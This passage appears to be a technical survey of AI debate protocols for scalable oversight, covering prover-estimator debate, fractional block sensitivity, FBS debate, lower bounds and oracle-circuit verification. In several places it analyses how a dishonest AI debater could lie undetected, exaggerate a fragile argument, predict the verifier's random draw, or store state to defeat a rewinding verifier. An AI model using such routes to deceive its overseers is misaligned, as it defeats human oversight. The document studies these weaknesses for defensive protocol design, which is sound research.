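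In the example with 81 questions, a more careful count shows that Bob may have to run Alice 2.8 billion times in one debate. Alice's choice of subclaim and her next declaration don't depend on z, so each step needs at most two runs of Alice instead of separate runs for every combination. Each of the four rounds has up to 330 million steps, and the start of the debate adds a smaller number. If Alice is a language model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each message, 2.8 billion runs require 2.8 trillion forward passes.

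Bob also can't do this work in parallel, because each step starts from the probabilities the previous one produced. If a run takes ten seconds, a single round could take about 200 years.

In the comments on the same post, Jacob Pfau raised the possibility that the existence of small circuits for Bob is too weak a result to matter in practice. The numbers above support this doubt for the construction itself. But they are upper bounds, and a trained Bob doesn't have to follow the construction. In the debate about the program with one bug, he could work out his probabilities from the number of modules and functions, without running Alice. Experiments would have to show whether trained networks find such shortcuts in general.

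Shared weights cause another difficulty, because the proof first fixes Alice and then builds a Bob to match her. If one network plays both roles, any change to Bob also changes Alice. Alice can also work out what Bob would answer to questions that never come up in the debate. Dwork and colleagues (2020) studied how much larger a predictor has to be if its testers have this kind of access. In the table, s is the size of the testers, n is the length of the input, and ε is the error allowed.

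| What the tester can see | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|
| the input and the outcome | O(s/ε²) |
| also the prediction for this input | O(s/ε²) |
| also the predictions for m inputs of its choice | s·m^(O(1/ε²)) |
| the predictor's complete code | n^(2^(O(1/ε²))), for testers of polynomial size |

The soundness proof uses the kind of access in the second row, since Alice sees nothing of Bob except the probabilities he states. An Alice with the same weights as Bob is closer to the third row. Even if the constant in the exponent is only 1, two extra predictions and an error of 0.1 multiply the size by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

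Dwork and colleagues also gave evidence that much of this increase is unavoidable. Their argument uses a chain of problems, each harder than the one before. A tester that can't solve a hard problem can query the predictor on easier ones and use those answers to check its prediction for the hard one, so fast testers can force the predictor to solve problems much harder than they could solve themselves. If, as they assume, there is no fast way to count the groups of k mutually connected points in a network, then the size of the predictor can't be a fixed polynomial in the size of the testers and 1/ε.

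These results apply to testers that may use their access to the predictor in any way. An Alice with Bob's weights might not learn to use that access at all, and shared weights also benefit Bob. In his replies to readers, Irving suggested letting Bob read Alice's context or her internal computations while keeping the two models similar, and expected that she could then hide nothing from him. This would take far less computation than running her billions of times. Irving did not expect it to work if Alice is a stronger or very different model, because she could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

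## What an honest prover must know, and how sturdy its argument must be

The soundness theorem limits what Alice can earn with false answers. It would hold even if she could never earn anything by telling the truth, so the protocol also needs a completeness theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against every Bob, however large, if her class contains a strategy that can answer all the subclaims and her argument still holds when their probabilities are slightly wrong.

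### One network for the whole tree

A problem is *provable within the class* A, for a given decomposition, if a single strategy in A correctly answers the question and every subclaim at every level, and correctly fills in the lines that the human judge may have to read at the bottom. The strategy is allowed to get some of this wrong on a fraction γ of the questions.

Alice needs a single strategy because she commits to one before the game draws a question. The strategy must cover every subclaim because Bob's errors decide which ones she will defend. With three subclaims per claim and four levels, she meets 13 claims in one debate, but the tree contains 121 and Bob can steer her to any of them. If a network gets each claim right with probability 99.9% and its errors are independent, it gets all 121 right on about 89% of questions. At 99% per claim, this drops to 30%.

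Knowing the answer to the question is therefore not enough. The prover must also be right about the subclaims, and a network can be too small for that. Suppose there are 1,000 scientific fields with 10,000 studies each, the question is whether most studies in a field support some claim, and the subclaims eventually come down to single studies. Suppose also that the results follow no pattern, so a network can only know them by storing them, which takes 10 million bits. A network with 500,000 weights of 16 bits holds 8 million bits. That is ample for the 1,000 answers to the main questions, but for most possible sets of results, the network can be right about every study in at most about 800 of the fields. A larger network that stores all the results is right about every study in every field, so the problem is provable for a class that contains the larger network but not for a class limited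 to the smaller one.

The same network can also meet the condition on some questions and fail it on others. For example, a network that can test whether a number is prime can answer every subclaim of the interval argument if the number is prime, since no interval then contains a factor, but not if the number is a product of two long primes.

### How far small errors spread

Bob's *error* on a subclaim is the probability he gives to the wrong answer. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every set of probabilities Bob could state for the 2^q combinations of answers,

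P(the combining rule returns the wrong conclusion) ≤ ρ × (Bob's largest error on any one subclaim).

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose 50 out of 99 do. Bob can pick one of the 50 at random and call it unsupportive. He is then wrong about each of those papers 2% of the time, but the majority verdict is wrong every time, so ρ is 50.

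Now suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the claim. Bob has to turn 17 of them to remove the majority, and even if he picks the 17 at random, he errs on each of the 66 with probability 17/66, or about 26%. So ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If two thirds of the papers are in favour, ρ approaches 4 as the literature grows, because Bob has to turn a sixth of all papers and can only choose from the two thirds in favour.

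The last column below shows what an honest Alice is guaranteed in a four-level debate if every level has the same structure and the designers set ρ to match.

| Rule and correct answers | Answers Bob must turn | ρ | Honest payoff, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority, 99 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1.98 | 0.033 |
| majority, 66 of 99 in favour | 17 | 3.88 | 0.0011 |
| majority, 50 of 99 in favour | 1 | 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
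| all must be true, and all 99 are | 1 | 99 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement for questions that depend on fuzzy judgement. They compare it to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. This is convincing for the 50 papers out of 99, but less so for the last row of the table, which also describes a mathematical proof with 99 necessary steps. Such a proof can be sound, yet the protocol gives Alice almost no reward for it.

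The examples with 99 papers also conflict with the soundness theorem. Its bound on Bob's circuit contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per level. For 99 subclaims, this factor is about 10⁸⁹, so a debate has to use far fewer. But Bob's circuit can be smaller than the full tree only if q is larger than ρ². For ρ = 4, that means at least 17 subclaims, which already make the factor about 2 × 10¹⁵.

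### The linear program behind ρ

The smallest ρ for which an argument is stable equals a quantity that complexity theorists had studied for other reasons. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, write that Tal introduced it and that Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan did so independently.

A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims such that flipping all their answers changes the conclusion. In the example with 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block. The *block sensitivity* is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Here it is 3, since three blocks use up 51 papers and leave only 15. The *fractional* block sensitivity is the largest total weight we can give to the sensitive blocks if each block B has a weight w_B of at least 0 and, for each subclaim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Finding this maximum is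 a linear program. Giving all blocks of 17 supporting papers the same weight, as large as the constraints allow, yields a total of 66/17.

To see why this number is ρ, we can treat Bob's stated probabilities as a random choice of which answers to flip. If his largest error is ε, he flips each subclaim with probability at most ε. Dividing the probability of each sensitive block by ε therefore gives weights that the program allows, and these add up to at most the fractional block sensitivity. So the probability of a wrong conclusion is at most ε times the fractional block sensitivity. For small ε, Bob can reach this limit by flipping each block with probability ε times its weight in the best solution.

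Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here, the dual gives each subclaim a weight t_i ≥ 0 and minimises the sum of the weights, subject to the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1. In the example, giving each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 meets this condition, and these weights also add up to 66/17. Since the two solutions have the same value, both are optimal.

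A checker can also use the dual weights to choose which subclaim to check. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, so a checker who picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. Li and colleagues later used this fact to build a different debate protocol.

### Why an honest Alice gets paid

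The honest Alice answers the question correctly and splits each claim as the decomposition prescribes. She calls Bob's probability too low if the current claim is true and too high if it is false. She always moves to the subclaim where Bob's error is largest.

We number the rounds from d down to 1, and 0 stands for the human judgement at the end. Let e_k be Bob's error on the current claim in round k, so e_d is his error on the original question. Round k has weight 1/ρ^k.

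If the verifier's draw in round k always led to the right conclusion about the current claim, Alice would gain e_k, times the weight. She gains less when the draw leads to the wrong conclusion. Since she is about to pick Bob's worst subclaim, his error on every subclaim is at most e_(k−1), and by stability the draw goes wrong with probability at most ρ·e_(k−1). Her average gain in round k is therefore at least

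(e_k − ρ·e_(k−1))/ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1).

The second term is the first term of the next round with a minus sign. When we add up the rounds, everything in between cancels and e_d/ρ^d − e_0 remains. The human judgement has weight 1 and earns Alice e_0, which cancels the last term. At the start of the debate, the verifier's draw matched her answer with probability 1 − e_d, which earned her (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1). Her total is at least

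(1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1) + e_d/ρ^d = (1 + (ρ − 1)·e_d)/ρ^(d+1).

This is smallest when e_d is 0, so Bob does best by giving the right answer to the question, and Alice then earns 1/ρ^(d+1).

A debate with a single level shows what happens if he doesn't. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of its three subclaims are, and exactly two are. For this rule ρ is 2, so Alice's initial answer is worth up to 1/4, the round has weight 1/2 and the human judgement has weight 1. A truthful Bob loses 1/4. Suppose Bob instead gives the claim a probability of 0, so that Alice gets nothing at the start. If he then gives true probabilities for the subclaims, the verifier's draw contradicts his 0 and Alice gains 1/2. He can stay consistent by calling one of the two true subclaims false, choosing each half of the time. The draw then agrees with his 0, but Alice picks one of these two subclaims, says that his probability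 of 1/2 for it is too low, and gains 1/2 from the human judgement. Either way, he loses twice as much as he would have by being truthful.

Bob can shrink his error by a factor of up to ρ in each round by spreading it over the subclaims, but the growing weights offset this by raising the stakes by the same factor.

### What fails if a condition fails

If the argument is more fragile than the protocol assumes, Bob can shrink his error faster than the stakes grow. Suppose the designers set ρ = 2 for a debate with four levels, but every claim in Alice's argument depends on a majority of 50 papers out of 99. Bob denies the true claim outright and divides his error by 50 in each round. He passes the consistency checks, and his final probability is off by 1/50⁴. The honest Alice earns 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 1/32.

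If the argument is sturdy but Alice can't answer the subclaims, she doesn't know which one Bob has wrong or in which direction. In the comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Irving explains that stability would be easy to get if the debater didn't have to be able to answer the subclaims. One could replace the problem with a polynomial over a finite number system that agrees with it on the original inputs. The polynomial's values at other points would supply plenty of independent evidence for every claim, but a debater who can answer the original question may have no feasible way to compute those values.

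In both cases the protocol no longer rewards a true answer, which makes it less useful. The soundness theorem still holds, because its proof uses neither condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

Alice's average payoff also indicates whether training has worked. With ρ = 2, d = 4 and η at 5% of the honest payoff, an average payoff of 0.03 means that at least 91% of her answers are right, provided Bob plays as well as the one in the soundness theorem. A high payoff against a weaker Bob may only mean that he misses her mistakes.

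### The error in the June 2025 theorem

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. In that version, the verifier drew the answers to the subclaims one at a time, and Bob gave each subclaim a probability *conditional* on the answers already drawn. The definition of stability concerned these conditional probabilities, and one of them carried over to the next round.

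The program with one faulty module out of three shows the problem with this. Both debaters know only that each module is faulty with probability 1/3. Suppose the verifier draws "module 1 is faulty". Given that draw, Bob's probability that module 2 is sound must be 1. But the draw was random and revealed nothing about the program, so module 2 is still sound with probability 2/3. Alice can pick module 2, say that 1 is too high, and gain an average of 1/3 times the weight, even though Bob stated exactly what he knew.

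The completeness proof also had a gap. The definition of stability required Bob's conditional probabilities to be nearly right after every possible sequence of draws, but the proof showed this only for the sequence actually drawn.

In the July 2026 version, Bob states probabilities for whole combinations, and stability depends on his overall error on each subclaim, whatever the verifier draws. In the example, his probability for module 2 stays at 2/3. The correction changed most of the quantities in the theorem:

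| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of ρ | below 1 | 1 or more |
| Growth of the stakes per round | 4/(ε(1 − ρ)) | ρ |
| Honest payoff, at least | (1 − ε)/n | 1/ρ^(d+1) |
| Gates in Bob's circuit | O(q·2^(2q)·n·d²/η²) | O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) |

In the first column, ε is the largest error the argument had to withstand, and the theorem used ρ = 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the stakes grew 80-fold per round, so the theorem guaranteed an honest Alice about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a debate with four levels.

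Under the old definition, ρ could be below 1 because small conditional errors are almost independent and so rarely coincide. Suppose an argument takes a majority vote of three true subclaims. If each conditional probability is off by at most 10%, the vote is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If only the overall error of each subclaim is limited to 10%, Bob can make the subclaims fail in pairs, and the vote is wrong 15% of the time. If he makes all the subclaims fail together, the conclusion is wrong as often as each subclaim is. Under the new definition, therefore, ρ can't be below 1 for any argument that could turn out wrong.

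The new definition also undoes a remedy for fragile arguments. The June 2025 version contained a theorem, based on John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts, that a majority vote over enough independent pieces of evidence could make an argument stable with ρ = 1/2. Using it required someone to know that the evidence was independent, which the protocol couldn't check. Under the new definition, such voting doesn't help an argument with three necessary steps. However much evidence supports each step, Bob can pick one of the three at random and call all of its evidence false. He is then wrong about each piece of evidence a third of the time, but wrong about the conclusion every time, so ρ is still at least 3.

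### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, commented on the post when the first version came out. She was impressed by the technical work, but thought the result should barely change how worried people are about obfuscated arguments in methods that split questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading and expected it to change in the next version, but the July 2026 version has the same title.

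Jacob Pfau, who is not an author of the paper, asked Barnes for her reasons. She replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, and that she had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting true arguments that the judge can't distinguish from obfuscated ones. The paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that the argument is sturdy.

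Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a short and sturdy argument for what they know. She thought counterexamples to the second possibility were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate without any translated examples. But she also thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

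The other way would be a protocol that distinguishes long, fragile arguments whose subject the debaters understand well enough to quickly see which branch contains any flaw from those where they would have no idea. A long proof in a field they know well is an example of the first kind, and the interval argument about prime factors is an example of the second. Prover-estimator debate gives an honest Alice a low reward for both.

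Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and said the team wanted to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments, because most experiments since the original ones had been too small to detect the problem. When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes answered that the definition excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. In her view, the key factor is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is dishonest while moving down the tree, which depends on the argument's length as well as its stability. Irving replied that Alice must also know the answers to the subclaims.

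The corrected definition of July 2026 no longer excludes such arguments, but it assigns them a large ρ and hence a tiny payoff, so Barnes's objection still applies. The debates at OpenAI also support the objection. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If an error of 1% is enough to lower the judge's confidence in a true conclusion below one half, ρ is about 50 or more. The honest debater knew the answers to these physics questions, but nobody has shown that sturdier arguments for those answers exist.

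Pfau proposed measuring how often debaters can find sturdy arguments by having them debate whether a textbook's proof used a certain theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking each step doesn't settle the question, and the honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in this setting.

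## A protocol that works against an opponent of any size

The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate constructs a different Bob for each Alice, which requires the true answers. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob can follow one short procedure against every Alice, however much she can compute. It covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, those where Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument survives small errors in them. They named it *FBS debate* after fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ.

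### The rules

The designers fix a combining rule, a width q, a depth d and the largest ρ they will accept. Alice answers the question, and each of the d rounds then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true or false. She loses if the combining rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what she said about the current claim.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at Alice's answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
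3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same computation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

After the last round, a person answers the one question that is left. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 papers support it, and the designers accept a sensitivity ρ of up to 4. If Alice says that 50 papers support it, Bob can name five of them and point out that an error about any one would overturn the majority. This shows that the sensitivity is at least 5, so Alice loses before anyone reads a paper. If she says that 66 support it, the sensitivity is about 3.9 and the debate continues.

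The limit applies to Alice's answers, whatever the truth is. If only 49 papers support the claim, one false answer would produce a majority, but Alice would then have to say "50" and would lose. To stay in the debate, she has to say at least 66, which takes at least 17 false answers. If Bob picks at random one of the 66 papers she says support the claim, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false answer.

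### Where Bob's odds come from

In the majority example, all supporting papers are equally important. For other rules, Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight in the dual of the linear program for ρ. The weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Suppose a claim about a drug is true if the trial data are genuine and at least two of three analyses show an effect. Alice says all four subclaims are true. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about either the data or at least two of the analyses. The best weights are 1 for the data and 1/2 for each analysis, which add up to 2.5. Bob therefore checks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time, which gives him at least a 40% chance of exposing either kind of lie. If he picked uniformly, he would expose fake data only 25% of the time.

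If Alice defends a false claim and passes both checks, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, so their total weight is at least 1, while the weight of all her answers is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice has to defend another false claim in the next round. After d rounds, she has lost with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

Bob needs randomness for this. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the dual weights as a fractional version of a *hitting set*, a set of positions that overlaps every sensitive block. For the 66 papers, the smallest ordinary hitting set has 50 members, because if Bob always checked the same 49, Alice could lie about the other 17 undetected. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013), which predates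 AI debate, describes a verifier that checks each position with probability equal to its weight. This verifier would read about four of the 66 papers on average and find a false answer at least 63% of the time.

### A debate over 970,299 questions

Suppose the debate has three levels. A majority of 99 papers decides the main claim, a majority of 99 checks decides whether a paper counts, and a majority of 99 small questions decides each check. The full tree then has 99³ = 970,299 small questions at the bottom for a person to answer.

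With ρ = 4, one run of the debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64. This bound is low, but it holds for each new run even if Alice remembers the earlier ones. After 293 runs, which require a person to answer 293 questions, Bob has exposed a false answer with probability at least 99%. If Alice is honest and has a sturdy argument, she wins every run.

The number of runs depends on ρ and d but not on q:

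| Largest ρ allowed, d = 3 | Chance that one run exposes a false answer, at least | Runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 35 |
| 4 | 1/64 | 293 |
| 10 | 1/1,000 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 1/125,000 | about 576,000 |
| 99 | 1/970,299 | about 4.5 million |

In the last row, Alice may use arguments in which all 99 subclaims have to be true, but verifying them would take more computation than asking every question in the tree. Li and colleagues describe the choice of ρ as a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify them.

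These figures assume that the judge never errs. If the judge answers a random 1% of the questions wrongly, an honest Alice loses at least one of 293 runs about 95% of the time. Testing her honesty would then mean counting her losses and comparing their rate with the expected 1%. A dishonest Alice would lose at least 2.5% of runs, and telling these two rates apart with 99% confidence takes about 1,600 runs.

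### What each debater has to compute

Bob has to solve the linear program, but he doesn't have to know whether any subclaim is true. The program has one constraint for every sensitive block, which means up to 1,023 constraints for 10 subclaims and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 99. This isn't a problem for a majority vote, because the supporting papers are interchangeable and the solution gives them all the same weight. For an arbitrary rule, even deciding whether a sensitive block exists can be as hard as any problem in NP. Li and colleagues give no running time for solving the program, but they assume a simple combining rule that everyone agrees on in advance, and the designers can choose one for which they know the solution.

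When Bob objects that an argument is too sensitive, he can prove it by listing at most q blocks with their weights, because a linear program with q constraints has an optimal solution with at most q nonzero weights. The verifier then runs the combining rule once per block to confirm that each block reverses the conclusion, and adds up the weights.

An ordinary program could do all of this, so Bob doesn't have to be a language model. A Bob who knows the subject can still do better than the procedure, because he can win in a single run if he recognises a false subclaim in every round.

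Alice has the harder job because, if honest, she must split each claim and answer all q subclaims correctly in every round, which comes to 297 answers per run in the example. Since Bob may pick any subclaim, she must be able to answer every claim in the tree, as in prover-estimator debate. But her work grows only in proportion to q, whereas the bound on Bob's circuit in prover-estimator debate contains the factor 2^(3q). Splitting a claim into 99 subclaims is therefore manageable here, though it would make that bound impractically large.

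Somebody also has to check that the splits are legitimate. Otherwise, Alice could list 99 papers and leave out the ones that contradict her claim. Li and colleagues require the combining rule to reject any split that doesn't clearly settle the claim, and people must be able to verify easily that the rule does this. The count of 293 judgements doesn't include this checking.

### Honesty without a model of the opponent

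The soundness theorem for FBS debate holds for every function Alice might compute, so it doesn't depend on the number of her weights, the length of her chain of thought or her tools. Her strategy class matters only for completeness, which requires it to contain the honest strategy. Bob's class must contain the sampling procedure, which stays the same whoever Alice is.

The guarantee also applies to each question separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound Alice's payoff only on average over questions, so she could lie about one question in a thousand and hardly change her average, even if that question is the most important. In FBS debate, she faces the same risk of exposure on that question as on any other.

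Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters. If Alice has a sturdy argument for the right answer, she wins by presenting it, whatever Bob does. If she gives a wrong answer, Bob wins with overwhelming probability over enough runs by following the procedure. If she is honest, he loses anyway, so following the procedure does not hurt him. His strategy is dominant only up to the small probability that the lie goes undetected in every run.

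Alice must not be able to predict Bob's draw before she commits to her answers. If both debaters have the same weights and Bob samples with a known seed, Alice can work out which subclaim he will pick and put her false answers elsewhere. The verifier can prevent this by making the draw in Bob's place.

Alice can also do better by lying when her only honest argument is fragile. Suppose the claim is true, but only 51 of the 99 papers support it and she has no other argument. If she says "51", the sensitivity is 25.5 and she loses immediately. If she says "66", 15 of her answers are false, but she may lose only about 1.5% of single runs. Rewarding her on single runs would therefore train her to exaggerate. With 293 runs per question, Bob would expose her about 99% of the time, but exaggerating would still be slightly better for her than losing for certain.

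The interval argument about prime factors fails for a similar reason. All the intervals have to be free of factors, so with ρ = 4 Alice can split a range into at most four parts, and three rounds cover only 64 numbers. The protocol therefore excludes both the obfuscated argument and the same argument about a number that really is prime. Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies here too.

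### Why nobody can do much better by asking people questions

Li and colleagues also proved that the factor ρ^d is unavoidable if the only access to human judgement is to ask questions. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into a single checker. This checker sees the entire tree, has unlimited computing power and may talk to Alice as much as it likes, and only its questions to the human-judgement oracle count. They assume that the sensitivity is at least ρ at every claim in the tree and that no two questions at the bottom are the same. A checker that errs with probability at most ε then needs at least

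(1 − 2ε)·ρ^d

questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error of 1%, this is 63 questions, compared with 293 in FBS debate.

The proof compares a world where Alice's claim is true with one where the human answers to a few questions are reversed, which makes the claim false. Alice sends the same messages in both worlds, so the checker can hardly tell them apart. Unless it happens to ask one of the reversed questions, it gets the same information and gives the same verdict.

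The reversed questions can be hard to find if we choose them at random. With one level and 66 of 99 papers in favour, we can reverse 17 of the 66 at random. Each of the 66 is then reversed with probability 17/66, so a checker that reads m papers finds a reversed one with probability at most 17m/66. With more levels, we reverse 17 of the subclaims, reverse each of these by reversing 17 of its own subclaims, and so on down to the human answers. The probabilities multiply, and in general the checker finds a reversed answer with probability at most m/ρ^d. A reliable checker must accept with probability at least 1 − ε in the first world and at most ε in the second, so m/ρ^d must be at least 1 − 2ε.

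Making Bob larger doesn't help here, since the two worlds differ only in human answers that he hasn't asked for. A larger Alice may know which answers have changed, but the checker can't distinguish an Alice who reports this truthfully from one who pretends to be in the other world.

The bound counts both Bob's and the judge's questions to the oracle. In practice, Bob's questions represent predictions of what a person would say, so people can answer far fewer questions than the bound suggests. Bob could go through 293 runs, predict the human answer at the end of each, and ask a person only when he expects Alice to be wrong. If his predictions are right, one human judgement is enough. Doubly-efficient debate also needs only one judgement for the same tree, as Li and colleagues note, but its debaters need time proportional to q^d.

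A protocol can get below the bound only if it uses some knowledge about human judgement beyond the answers to its questions. The proof treats every pattern of human answers as possible, including one in which only the reversed answers differ. If human answers depend on one another, a checker can infer some of them from others. In the extreme case, all the questions at the bottom are the same, and the checker needs only one answer.

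Classical interactive proofs are more powerful because they use the verifier's code, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do the same with a person. They also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's computing power. In the proof, a lying Alice sends exactly the messages she would send if her claim were true, but a limited Alice may be unable to compute them.

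### Assuming more about the computation

Chen and colleagues make such additional assumptions and do without Bob. They study *oracle circuits*, whose gates may query the oracle. One of their protocols is for robust circuits, which tolerate errors in a fraction ε of the oracle's answers:

1. Alice runs the whole circuit and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list of all questions and answers. The fingerprint lets her reveal single entries later but not change them.
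2. She gives a short proof that a list with this fingerprint leads to her conclusion.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has Alice reveal them, and asks the oracle whether the answers are right.

If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, and the verifier misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%.

Li and colleagues point out that robustness in this sense implies a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, with equal weights for all answers. FBS debate allows unequal weights, which matters in the tree with 99 subclaims per claim. If 66 of the subclaims at each claim agree with its conclusion, Alice needs at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers at the bottom, about 0.5% of the total, to reverse the main conclusion.

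| | FBS debate | Robust oracle circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one human judgement exposes a false conclusion | at least 1/64 | about 1/197 |
| Judgements for 99% | 293 | 908 |
| What Alice evaluates | 297 subclaims per run | all 970,299 questions |
| When Alice's argument is fixed | during the debate | before it starts |

The last two rows matter more than the first two. Alice can take part in FBS debate if she knows from experience whether a large subclaim is true, while the circuit requires her to work through everything beneath it. Someone also has to write the circuit down in advance. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle tasks that people can't describe this way because they don't know how to do them.

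The fingerprint is secure only against an Alice who runs in polynomial time. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by restoring the AI model to a saved state before each question, so that its answer can't depend on the other questions. This fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. In the paper's experiment, the oracle was an image classifier that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels. For circuits with between 256 and 67 million oracle gates, the verifier asked the oracle a median of about 76 questions, and the chance of accepting a false result was 2⁻⁴⁰. With random sampling, 76 checks achieve this only if a false result requires wrong answers at about 30% of the gates, so these circuits were much sturdier than a majority of 66 out of 99 papers. Verification was faster than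 direct evaluation once a circuit had about seven million oracle gates, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest circuit.

### Assuming more about the oracle

Chen and colleagues' other assumption is that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite number system. Under this assumption, a single query is enough for any circuit, robust or not. Alice commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all the questions and another, F, that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random number u, learns G(u) and F(u) from Alice, and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so even one wrong answer in the list makes this check fail almost every time.

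This is consistent with the lower bound, because the proof of the bound needs to reverse some of the oracle's answers without affecting the others, and the polynomial connects them all. The assumption suits databases, which a standard construction can extend to such a polynomial, but it doesn't suit people, because G(u) is usually not a question anyone could understand.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses an oracle that digitally signs every answer. Alice can then prove that she used genuine answers, and she can't pretend that the oracle's answers are different. The method works for every oracle computation and doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust circuit. If the oracle is a laboratory or a database, signing adds little work to each answer. But if it is a person, that person has to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer,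 so the method saves no human judgement the first time Alice runs it.

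## Equilibria among neural networks, and whether training reaches them

In FBS debate, an Alice with a sturdy argument does best by being honest, whatever Bob does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, because the strategy Bob needs may depend on Alice's. Its outcome therefore depends on the pair of strategies that training settles on. Such a pair has to exist among networks of bounded size, and training has to find it.

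### Equilibria in a finite class

If Alice and Bob each choose from a finite set of networks, the game can be written as a huge table with a row for each of Alice's networks, a column for each of Bob's, and an average payoff in every cell. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player picks a network at random with fixed probabilities. A Stackelberg equilibrium exists even without randomization, because a finite set always contains best replies.

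These two solutions can give very different payoffs. In matching pennies, Alice breaks even on average if she plays heads and tails with equal probability, but loses every game if she commits to one deterministic network.

A private random number fixes this simple case, since a network can turn it into heads or tails. It doesn't help when each side of the coin takes a different skill and the network can't learn both. Suppose Alice may show heads only if she proves a theorem in algebra, and tails only if she translates a passage of Sanskrit, and networks of her size can learn only one of these skills. She can still break even by drawing an algebra network or a translation network at random for each game, but any single network always shows the same side and loses.

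A deterministic network could also make its choice hard to predict by having it depend on the question in a complicated way, for instance by showing heads whenever a hash of the question is even. This works against a Bob who can't compute the hash. In prover-estimator debate, however, Bob's circuits can run Alice, so he can compute her choice in advance.

### One network that imitates many

In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) studied when a single pair of networks can replace such mixtures. They wanted to explain why training one image generator against one detector of fake images works well in practice, even though the usual theory guarantees an equilibrium only for mixtures of generators and detectors.

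Minimax theorems require strategies that players can average without losing payoff. Averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a network that plays badly. Gidel and colleagues therefore assume that players can average what the networks compute, rather than their weights, without losing payoff. For example, choosing between two networks by a fair coin toss gives an expected payoff equal to the average of theirs. Debate fits this assumption if we treat a network as a random choice among deterministic strategies, made once before the debate starts.

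Their proof has three steps:

1. Allow every mixture of networks. An equilibrium then exists, by a minimax theorem that Sion published in 1958.
2. Show that a mixture of only K networks comes within ε of this equilibrium.
3. Build one larger network that contains all K. A random number between 0 and 1 effectively selects which of them determines the output, so the size grows roughly in proportion to K.

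The argument from Hoeffding's inequality that gave the number of debates needed to test a whole set of strategies also shows how large K may have to be. If we draw K networks from Alice's equilibrium mixture and let her choose evenly among them, some choice of K networks comes within ε of the mixture's payoff against every one of Bob's |B| strategies as soon as

K > 2·ln|B|/ε².

For the 8-billion-weight class, ln|B| is at most 8.9 × 10¹⁰, so ε = 0.1 gives a K of about 1.8 × 10¹³. A single network containing all K networks would have about 1.4 × 10²³ weights. The bound of Gidel and colleagues has the same form, except that it uses the opponent's number of weights in place of ln|B| and includes an extra logarithmic factor.

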